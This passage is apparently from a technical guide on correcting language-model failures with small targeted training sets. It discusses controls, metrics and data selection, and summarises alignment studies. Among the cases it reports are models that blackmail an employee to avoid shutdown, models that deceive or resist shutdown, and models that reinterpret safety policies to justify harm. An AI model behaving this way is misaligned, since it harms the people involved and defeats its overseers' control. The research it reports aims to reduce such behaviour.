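When the model already has the ability, a few hundred varied examples are a reasonable starting point, along with about as many look-alikes where the correction shouldn't apply. The developer can then train on half and twice that number, keeping the general data fixed, and compare how often the model still fails and how often it overcorrects. Most of the evidence for this range comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none of the experiments tested different numbers of expert-written corrections on a leading 2026 model.

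The table compares the main results, including two from earlier sections. Each share is the number of targeted examples divided by the total number of examples in the training run or stage that included them.

| Study | Author of the examples | Number | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-3.5, with human review | 500 to 1,000 | 2.4% to 4.8% | Much less harmful answers |
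| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-3.5, with human review | 2,000 | 9.1% | Overcautious answers to more than half of the harmless test prompts |
| Kim and Kim | GPT-3.5, rewritten by Llama as bare refusals | 256 to 2,048 | 20% to 67% | Proper answers to harmless prompts fell from 48% to 16% as the number rose |
| Zhou and colleagues | Researchers, partly adapting forum comments | 30 dialogues | 2.9% | Excellent replies rose from 45% to 76% |
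| Wei and colleagues | A program using a template | Up to 100,000 before filtering | 16% | Larger models rejected false sums despite the user's opinion |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 | 1 | 100% of a final stage | Restored refusals that earlier training had removed |
| Min and colleagues | A program that swapped subjects and objects | 1,215 | Under 0.5% | BERT's accuracy on misleading sentence pairs rose from 28% to 73% |
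| Solaiman and Dennison | A professional writer, with the researchers | 80 | 100% of a final stage | GPT-3's ratings rose in all eight categories |

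## Measuring the effect against broader training

Suppose a model corrects 40 per cent of the false claims in a challenge set, then 70 per cent after a developer adds 500 targeted examples to its training. The 30-point rise doesn't prove that the targeting worked, because another round of training on ordinary data, or 500 well-written answers on any subject, might have produced part of it. To find out what the targeting added, the developer has to train other models for comparison.

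### Four comparisons

The results below are invented. The developer has 20,000 general examples as well as the 500 targeted ones.

| Model | Training data | False claims corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | 40% |
| Same amount of general data | 20,500 general examples | 43% |
| Control dataset | 20,000 general and 500 control examples | 50% |
| Targeted | 20,000 general and 500 targeted examples | 70% |
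| Much larger general set | 200,000 general examples | 65% |

Three of the 30 points come from further training of any kind. Another seven come from careful writing in the right format, which the control examples share with the targeted ones. The targeted content accounts for the other 20.

The control examples should come from the same writers and match the targeted ones in length and subject. They should also be answers to questions, unlike the control passages in PALMS. For the mile failure, the questions could be about distances and dates, with no claim from the user.

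Training on the larger general set tests whether the developer needs targeted examples. If the model reaches 65 per cent after training on 200,000 general examples and also improves at programming, a developer who already has those examples may reasonably decide not to write targeted ones. If it reaches only 45 per cent, more general data is not a substitute for targeted examples.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) report in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* that researchers who study ways of selecting training data often leave out the easiest comparison, which is with the untouched model. In some of the paper's experiments, even the best selection methods did not improve on that model.

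### Matching by examples, tokens or compute

The trained models should get equal amounts of training, except for the one with the larger set. Counting examples is the simplest way to match them, but it fails when the examples differ in length.

*DataEvolver* (2026), which describes an automatic system for preparing training data, checks for this problem. The main experiments used equal numbers of raw and prepared examples, but an extra experiment used 1.5 million tokens of each instead. The model trained on prepared data still did better, scoring 92.2 per cent against 89.0 on the harder of two sets of science questions and 98.4 against 86.5 on the easier one.

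Answer length can also differ between datasets without causing the difference in results. In *From Macro to Micro* (2025), a study of variety in training data, models trained on longer answers tended to score higher. When the researchers restricted every dataset to answers of about 500 tokens, the relationship between variety and performance stayed the same.

Matching by compute, the number of arithmetic operations, matters most when a developer uses a model to choose the examples. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and that running a model takes about two. By this estimate, a model that reads a pool of 100 million tokens to pick one million uses about 33 times as much compute as one pass of training on the million it picks. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained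 Data Selection*, therefore set a single limit $K$ for both costs:

$$C_T(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_v(x) \le K.$$

$C_T(S)$ is the cost of training on the selected set $S$, and $C_v(x)$ is the cost of scoring one example $x$ from the pool $D$.

Training on expert-written examples takes hardly any compute, but the experts' wages can cost more than the training run. A developer comparing these examples with free public data should either train on the same number of tokens from each and report the wages separately, or give both the same total budget, as Banerjee and colleagues did for preferences.

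The training settings need to match too. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a set of reference models for comparing pretraining datasets, uses one recipe for every dataset, because if the recipe were tuned separately for each, a dataset could rank higher through more tuning. Its developers acknowledge that a different recipe might change the ranking. Trying the same number of settings on each dataset is also fair.

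### Luck, raters and held-out tests

A model's score on a 200-question test has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points when it gets half the questions right, since $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 200} \approx 0.035$. Scores also vary between training runs because the random order of the examples affects the final model. Training each model at least three times gives a rough idea of this variation, and a gain smaller than the variation is weak evidence of improvement.

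Picking the best of many versions exaggerates a result further. If a developer makes 150 equally good versions of a model and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. The developer can remove this bias by choosing the version with one test and reporting its score on a separate held-out test that is unlike the training examples.

Raters should not know which model produced each answer, because someone who has spent weeks writing corrections may favor the corrected model. The raters for PALMS and Med-PaLM worked blind. Blinding can fail if the training leaves an obvious mark on the answers, such as opening words copied from the corrections, so it helps to ask raters afterwards whether they could tell the models apart.

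A capability check also has to be precise enough. With only 200 questions, a loss of five points is hard to distinguish from chance.

### The closed fraction

A gain of five points is more impressive on a test where only ten were available than on one where 60 were. The closed fraction allows for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}.$$

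The baseline is the untouched model's score, and the optimum is usually 1. A result of 0 means no change, 1 means a perfect score, and a negative result means the model got worse.

Suppose the corrected model goes from 0.40 to 0.70 on false claims that it should correct. It has closed 0.30 of a possible 0.60, or 0.50. On board games and other cases where it should accept the user's figure, it goes from 0.50 to 0.55, which closes 0.05 of a possible 0.50, or 0.10. The arithmetic mean of the two fractions is

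$$\frac{0.50 + 0.10}{2} = 0.30,$$

and the geometric mean is

$$\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.10} \approx 0.22.$$

The arithmetic mean depends only on the total improvement across tests. A model that closed 0.60 of the gap on the first test and none on the second would score 0.30, the same as a model that closed 0.30 on both. Their geometric means would be zero and 0.30. The geometric mean therefore favors improvement on every test, which suits a family of contrast pairs, where a model can easily get better at one half by getting worse at the other. Its drawback is that one test with no measurable improvement reduces the score to zero, however large the gains on the others.

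The fraction of the gap closed also magnifies chance differences when the baseline is high. A chance gain of 0.03 closes 5% of the gap to a perfect score from a baseline of 0.40, but 30% from a baseline of 0.90.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used the geometric mean of closed fractions to compare corrections for ten failures:

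- sycophancy
- complying with jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs
- seeking power
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, they chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

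Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours to devise corrections for each failure. An agent would propose a method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any result, train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and receive its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but never saw the test questions.

The rules barred the agents from writing the training answers themselves or taking them from a stronger model. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 94 per cent used templates or other programs to make examples, 88 per cent used public datasets and 74 per cent used the target model's own outputs. More than half included matched pairs, which resemble contrast pairs.

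For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the unmodified model on a held-out benchmark. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then used held-out scores to pick one of the leading methods and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model generates conversations to provoke the failure and another grades the result. The chosen methods reduced nearly all the failures, both in the original models and in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

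Scoring each method on several benchmarks was important. When agents worked on hidden instructions with only one benchmark, their winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. It widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on one benchmark the agents had not been trying to improve, and closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on another.

#### The comparison with people

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 training methods, covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each proposal and did not write the examples. Chen and colleagues implemented each method and trained the model with it three times.

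The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people closed 20 per cent. Starting new groups of agents from the human ideas worked no better than letting the agents choose their own direction.

The comparison strongly favoured the agents, which could see a result and try again, while the people could not revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods per failure, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The comparison also provides no evidence about whether people or models write better examples.

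The best human and agent methods for reducing deception were similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer with or without pressure, and both included prompts whose premise was true. The agent's method used stricter pairs of prompts, identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The target answers accepted the true statement and corrected the false one, much like the first two examples in the mile family.

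#### Size of the training set

Larger training sets did not generally produce better scores. Chen and colleagues could determine the training set size for 1,449 methods from their descriptions. The median size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For seven of the ten failures, size and score were almost uncorrelated.

Power seeking was the clearest exception. The lowest-scoring tenth of its methods used an average of 286 examples, while the highest-scoring tenth used an average of 530. The methods differed in many other ways, so this evidence can't show the effect of adding data to one fixed method.

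In a separate experiment on sycophancy, the training method mattered more than the data. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0 per cent of the gap when they used public data, and 4.5 per cent when they could generate data freely. The figure rose to 18.7 per cent when they could also train the model to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. Agents without these restrictions reached 26.4 per cent.

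This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning may not cure sycophancy, but the evidence comes from one run of each kind on a 2-billion-parameter model. None of the runs used answers that experts had written to correct sycophancy.

#### A comparison with a released model

The most direct comparison with broader training used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some supervised training relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures at once and could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data.

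The model trained on those examples scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, and the released Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent. The 65 per cent may be somewhat too high because it is the best result on the audit score that Sonnet 5 was optimising. Chen and colleagues point out that Tülu 3, an open training recipe, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs and Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. However, those datasets served different models and wider purposes.

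Chen and colleagues also caution that they studied only failures that existing tests can measure, and that those tests are imperfect guides to behaviour in real use. They did not check whether the corrections would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They add that the people who contributed ideas may not represent the strongest researchers in the field.

The capability check covered only general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and it was imprecise. A method generally passed unless a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods all passed, even though they lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. A developer would probably consider a loss of that size serious.

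In another experiment, agents worked on ten kinds of failure in a 32-billion-parameter model, and a check on needless refusals was harder to pass. The score combined the fraction closed for each failure, with a penalty for any that hadn't improved. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but refused harmless requests more often than the original model. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6.

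### One simple example per behaviour

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes the limit on side effects in its test. A model gets one simple example of each behaviour it should learn, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The test uses a harder case, such as a paragraph that describes Mauritius and leads up to the name of its capital. The model passes if it gives "Port Louis" a probability of at least 20 per cent at that point.

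The training must hardly affect the model's predictions on ordinary text. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters and $\theta$ for the new ones, the average loss on a general collection of text must satisfy

$$\frac{\text{average of } -\log p_\theta(x)}{\text{average of } -\log p_{\theta_0}(x)} \le 1 + \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a model whose loss was 3 may go no higher than 3.0003.

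Hewitt and colleagues used six datasets on subjects including capitals, company bosses, stereotypes and rare verbs. They made most of the training examples from templates or existing datasets, and GPT-4 wrote the paragraphs for one training set and some of the tests. They chose the training settings on one group of examples, then trained and tested the model on another.

The table shows how much three methods raised the average success rate of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that started at 40.2 per cent. The method in the last column trains a much smaller model, then adds the resulting change in the smaller model's predictions to GPT-J's.

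| Allowed rise in loss | Train all parameters | Train a few added parameters | Add changes from a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.5 points | 10.8 points | 8.3 points |
| 0.01% | 2.3 points | 6.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 0.001% | 0.0 points | 1.0 point | 4.1 points |

Training all the parameters looks like the best method under the loosest limit, but it achieves nothing under the tightest. A developer who compared only the gains on the target behaviour could choose the method that most changes the model's other behaviour.

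The average loss over general text can hide damage to rare cases. If conversions of miles are rare in the text, a model could start disputing all of them without visibly raising the loss. Hewitt and colleagues therefore added what they call hard negatives, which resemble the look-alikes in the mile family. For capitals, these are paragraphs about a country that lead up to the name of a city other than its capital.

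The hard negatives did reveal a problem with one dataset, which trains a model to give "he" and "she" about equal probability after a job title. Training a few added parameters on it kept the Pythia models, another open family, within the 0.01 per cent limit, but made them much worse at choosing the right pronoun when the text had already used one for that person.

This standard is hard for a chat model to meet, because its developers usually want to change its style as well as a few facts. It better suits a late correction to a finished model that already works well.

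### Selecting examples instead of writing them

A developer may not need to write examples if useful ones already exist in a large public collection. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, developed a way to find them from a few examples of the desired ability. It relies on the gradient, written $\nabla\ell$, which lists how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss $\ell$ on an example. Simple training on a candidate example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on a target example $z'$ by approximately

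$$-\eta\, \nabla\ell(z) \cdot \nabla\ell(z').$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on the candidate should lower the loss on the target. LESS compares only the directions, because short answers tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise win too often. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model briefly on a random 5 per cent of the collection.
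2. Calculate a compressed gradient for every example in the collection.
3. Compare these with the gradients of the target examples and keep the best-matching 5 per cent.
4. Train the final model on the selected examples.

The collection had about 270,000 examples, some with answers written by people and some adapted from older language datasets. Xia and colleagues compared training on the selected examples with training on a random 5 per cent of the collection and on all of it. The table gives the results for two of their three models. MMLU is the broad multiple-choice exam, TyDiQA has questions in nine languages, and BBH tests reasoning.

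| Model | Test | Full collection | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | TyDiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | TyDiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

Across all three models, the selected examples beat the random ones in all nine comparisons and beat the full collection in five. The full collection may contain material that interferes with a particular task, which would explain how a twentieth of the examples could work better.

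Training directly on the target examples (between 9 and 285 per test) gave much worse results. The examples were more useful for selecting training data than as the whole training set.

Later studies found methods that used less compute and often did as well. Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from 200,000 for each of seven tests. LESS averaged 44.2, compared with 42.2 for a random selection balanced across sources. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the examples instead of their gradients, averaged 46.4. With 5.8 million examples to choose from, the simpler method reached 50.5, while LESS required too much compute to run. Several other methods did worse than random selection.

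Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models and found that LESS and other compute-heavy selection methods were almost never the best use of a fixed amount of compute. They estimate that gradient-based selection becomes worthwhile when the model being trained is about ten times the size of the model selecting the data. It can also make sense for a developer with many tasks, who can reuse the collection's gradients. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, likewise recommends simple rules or random selection when there isn't enough later training to justify the extra compute.

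Nayak and colleagues report more favourable results for gradient-based selection. They varied the number of selected examples from 500 to 10,000. Gradient-based selection often did best with small sets, provided the algorithm chose examples for each target in turn. As the sets grew, its advantage shrank and random selection often caught up. The ranking of methods also changed when they used a different collection. Selection may therefore be most useful for sets small enough that expert writing is also affordable.

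None of these experiments compared selected examples with newly written ones. A fair test for the mile failure would train one model on 500 selected examples and another on 500 newly written ones, with the same number of tokens and the same general data. The selected set could work better if the collection already contains hundreds of good corrections. If most of the collection's answers accept the user's figure, selection can't supply the missing corrections, and someone has to write them.

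The two approaches can also work together. A developer could write a few dozen examples, use them to search for similar ones, and spend the rest of the writing budget on cases the search didn't find. The same calculation might identify general examples that work against the correction, because their gradients should point in the opposite direction.

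## How far a correction spreads and what else it changes

After training on the mile examples, a model might correct only false conversions, or it might correct false claims on every subject. It might also become colder towards users who have made no mistake. A test that contains only conversions could give all of these models the same score, so a developer needs other tests to tell them apart.

| Where behaviour changes | The model after the mile training | A test that would show it |
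|---|---|---|
| Only on similar prompts | Corrects false conversions but still accepts a false treaty date | False claims on subjects absent from the training examples |
| Across the wider fault | Corrects false dates, prices and medical claims too | The same test, plus other kinds of undue agreement, such as praise for a weak essay |
| In unrelated behaviour | Answers curtly or refuses harmless requests | An audit of behaviour that nobody meant to change |

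A correction can spread usefully, as when BERT improved on relative clauses after training on swapped nouns. It can also have unwanted effects. LLaMA gave overcautious answers after safety training, and GPT-3 showed new biases after PALMS. A developer should want more spread when the visible failure is a sign of a larger fault than when it is the whole fault.

### Training against a blackmail test

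Anthropic had to decide this about blackmail. In 2025 it published tests of models acting as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as email. In one fictional scenario, a model reads in a company's email that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. In these tests, models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose an employee to avoid being shut down.

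*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this fault. The researchers mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged its rate of misaligned actions over three tests that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

They traced the fault to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

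To reduce misaligned actions, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations very similar to the tests. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave in such situations. The rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

The researchers then had Claude write new answers under instructions to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and they deleted these instructions before training. Claude had resisted the temptation without the instructions too, but with them it said more about why. The model rules out sabotage in a sentence in one transcript written without the instructions, while in one written with them it explains that changing the data would falsify records and plans to object through proper channels. Training on the answers written with the instructions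 cut the rate to about 3 per cent.

| Training data, all written by Claude | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning as well | 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

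The 3 per cent figure comes from the best of several sets of instructions. The researchers chose that set using the same tests, so the figure may look slightly better than it should. The gap between 15 and 3 per cent is too large for this to explain, and the pattern was similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the smallest dataset in the table, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act on more of the network without human approval. The model declines to recommend a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up human approval. Three million tokens of these conversations, which involve no blackmail or threat to the model, worked as well as 85 million tokens of situations resembling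 the tests.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these conversations, guided by Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. The model drafted a prompt related to one section of the constitution, revised it, and wrote an answer. It then reread the whole conversation alongside that section and rewrote the answer. People also gave it feedback on its drafts, for example that real users rarely introduce themselves by name.

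Without the final rewrite of the answers, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out the revision of the prompts gave a rate of 2 per cent, within the margin of error. Advice about dilemmas therefore did little unless the answers were very good. The experiment doesn't show whether experts would have rewritten the answers better than Claude did.

Kutasov and colleagues believe the advice worked because it taught the model ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. That seems likely, although the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways. Kim and Kim's results on refusals are consistent with this explanation, since reasons that fitted the request caused less overcorrection than stock apologies.

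### When to train on the failure itself

The strongest argument against training on situations like the tests came from a broader, automated audit of the model's behaviour. Direct training did not reduce misalignment on this held-out audit, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern. It had trained on situations like the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Much of the fault remained after direct training, but the tests no longer detected it.

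Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak. In that case, the behaviour on the test is itself the problem, so training on similar cases fixes what the developer wants fixed. Blackmail was a sign of a much broader failure, and training on similar cases was likely to correct only the blackmail.

False conversions fall in between. If the model accepts false claims only about measurements, direct corrections are suitable. If it defers to users on every subject, a developer might add conversations in which a user asks how to tell a manager that a figure in a report is wrong. This suggestion is based only on an analogy with Anthropic's advice data, and the developer would have to test it on both false and true claims.

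Anthropic also trained on model-written documents about the constitution and model-written stories about admirable AIs. In one series of experiments, a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The researchers warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and that none of these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

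### Teaching the reasons first

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether documents like these change what a model learns from later examples. A model spec, such as Anthropic's constitution, is a document that describes how a model should behave. After pretraining, their method trains the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tunes it on examples of the behaviour.

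In a toy experiment, researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese examples were consistent with both values, and the documents determined which one the model learned.

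The researchers then tried a version of the blackmail problem, in which a model working as an email agent finds out it may be replaced and can leak company secrets or endanger an employee. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with no tools.

| Model | Before | Examples with written-out reasoning | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

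The documents also reduced the number of examples needed. After training on 41 million tokens of them, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3-32B needed a sixtieth as many when the examples contained no written-out reasoning and a tenth as many when they did. With very many reasoning examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, so the method is most useful when examples are scarce. These comparisons come from one training run at each size.

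Li and colleagues also compared specs that shared the same five rules. With the rules alone, models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this 20 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation of the values behind the rules reduced the rate to 2 per cent, while adding detailed subrules of about the same length reduced it to 12 per cent. This suggests that explaining a rule may be a good use of an expert's time, even if a model then writes all the examples.

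### How 164 examples overrode the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this kind of control is fragile. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of model-written documents described AIs that follow a charter of fair allocation, and another described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. A program then produced 8,192 fine-tuning examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

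When the motives later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2 per cent) with ones in which the AI chose the cheapest crew against the charter, and repeated the fine-tuning. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, despite 190 million tokens of training on the documents. In the opposite experiment, examples favouring the charter cut a profit-seeking model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 per cent.

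The result makes sense because the 164 examples were the only fine-tuning examples that distinguished between the two motives. The other 8,028 fitted both, so they didn't push the model toward either one. Contrast pairs apply the same principle deliberately. For the mile failure, a few board-game examples may teach the model more about when to accept a false figure than thousands of conversations in which the user's figure is correct.

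The model that had switched to the cheapest crew still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that followed the charter, so a developer who only asked the models about their values would have missed the difference in their behavior.

Corrections also spread only partly to rules that the examples didn't cover. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but the examples covered only five of its seven deciding rules. With the documents, GLM-4.5-Air's use of the other two rules rose from 19 to 53 per cent, and Gemma 3 27B's rose from 26 to 37 per cent. Removing worked cases of those two rules from the documents made the improvement smaller. In an invented programming language, models even became less likely to use the rules without examples as fine-tuning went on.

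Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition, and their trading world is much simpler than real use. They also tested the models that Li, Wichers and colleagues released and measured similar misalignment rates. When they trained on examples that contradicted the spec, the documents still helped at every level, but the benefit shrank faster than the original results suggested. Contrary examples in later training data therefore remain a problem even after a model has learned the principles.

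### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, which OpenAI's researchers reversed with a few correct answers, is a more extreme kind of spread. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Experts surveyed before publication failed to predict this, according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*.

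*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reproduced the effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote the questions and both correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct ones did not. After training on incorrect advice about cars, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Rewarding bad answers through reinforcement learning also produced the effect, so it doesn't depend on imitating them.

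*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found emergent misalignment in three families of models, including in a model with only half a billion parameters. But *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that five of six models fine-tuned on bad advice showed almost no broad misalignment, and attributes this to the ordinary chat data in the training mixture.

Targeted examples are meant to be correct, so they should not normally cause misalignment, but a set can contain mistakes. OpenAI's researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 and found mild misalignment once a quarter of the health answers or three quarters of the code answers were incorrect. Internal signs of a change appeared when only 5 per cent were incorrect, while the model was still passing the tests for misalignment. A few wrong answers in a targeted set are therefore unlikely to make a model misaligned, but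 passing those tests doesn't prove that the answers had no effect.

### Personas and distance

OpenAI's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and some of them are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice. When the model is then trained on examples of bad advice, making such a character more active lowers the training loss, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

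To find evidence for this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components, many of which correspond to recognisable kinds of text. One component responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

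In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar components in four open models. Strengthening a single component produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a new persona. They argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation and depends on how close a prompt is to the training data. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers that represents prompt $x$ inside the model before the harmful training, and $\bar h$ the average list for the training prompts. The distance is

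$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \bar h\big),$$

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers afterwards. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose.

That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers grouped up to 20 prompts at a time and chose the internal layer with the best result. Still, the relationship was nearly absent in the same models before the harmful training. It was also absent when the researchers told a model to play an evil character, which is their main argument against the persona explanation.

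When the researchers changed the form of the examples, rewriting bad medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. So a developer who wants a correction to reach ordinary conversation should write most of the examples as ordinary conversations.

The two explanations may be compatible. A persona could explain how the model behaves after the training, and distance could explain which prompts bring out that behaviour. Distance alone doesn't easily explain why training on advice to users changed how Claude behaved as an email agent, although Kutasov and colleagues did not report how far apart the model represented the two kinds of prompt.

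### Containing and reversing the spread

A model can learn a fault without the broad change, but the narrow version is harder to produce. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that the general solution is more stable and efficient than the narrow one. In an earlier post by the same group, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the researchers kept the fault narrow with a penalty. In general form, training minimises

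$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, D(\theta, \theta_0),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the narrow examples, $D$ measures how far the model's predictions on other subjects have moved from those of the original model $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

The same penalty could protect unrelated behaviour during a correction, but the other subjects would have to be chosen carefully. If the developer includes conversations in which users misstate treaty dates, the penalty will stop the correction from spreading to them, and the model will keep making its old mistakes there.

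Training for less time may also help. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that broad misalignment usually grew as the model fitted the narrow data more closely.

OpenAI's repair of the insecure-code model shows that a correction can reduce broad misalignment without reducing insecure coding to the same degree. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and 120 examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. After longer training, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour remained above its original level.

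*An Emergent Mirage* casts doubt on even faster repairs. Its 40 good examples of financial advice had much longer answers than the bad ones. When the researchers made the answers similar in length, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared.

### Ordinary-looking data with unexpected effects

Unlike insecure code, some datasets look harmless but still change a model in unintended ways. Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest.

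In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for more cases and found 6,575 model-written datasets that looked like normal training data but produced one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving or writing as if it were the nineteenth century. Each dataset had about 150 examples, a typical size for a targeted set. One consisted of everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

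Machine learning researchers looked at 64 of these datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviours each would produce. In 63 per cent of trials, the 21 participants who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the dataset did produce. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because many datasets produced several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 per cent.

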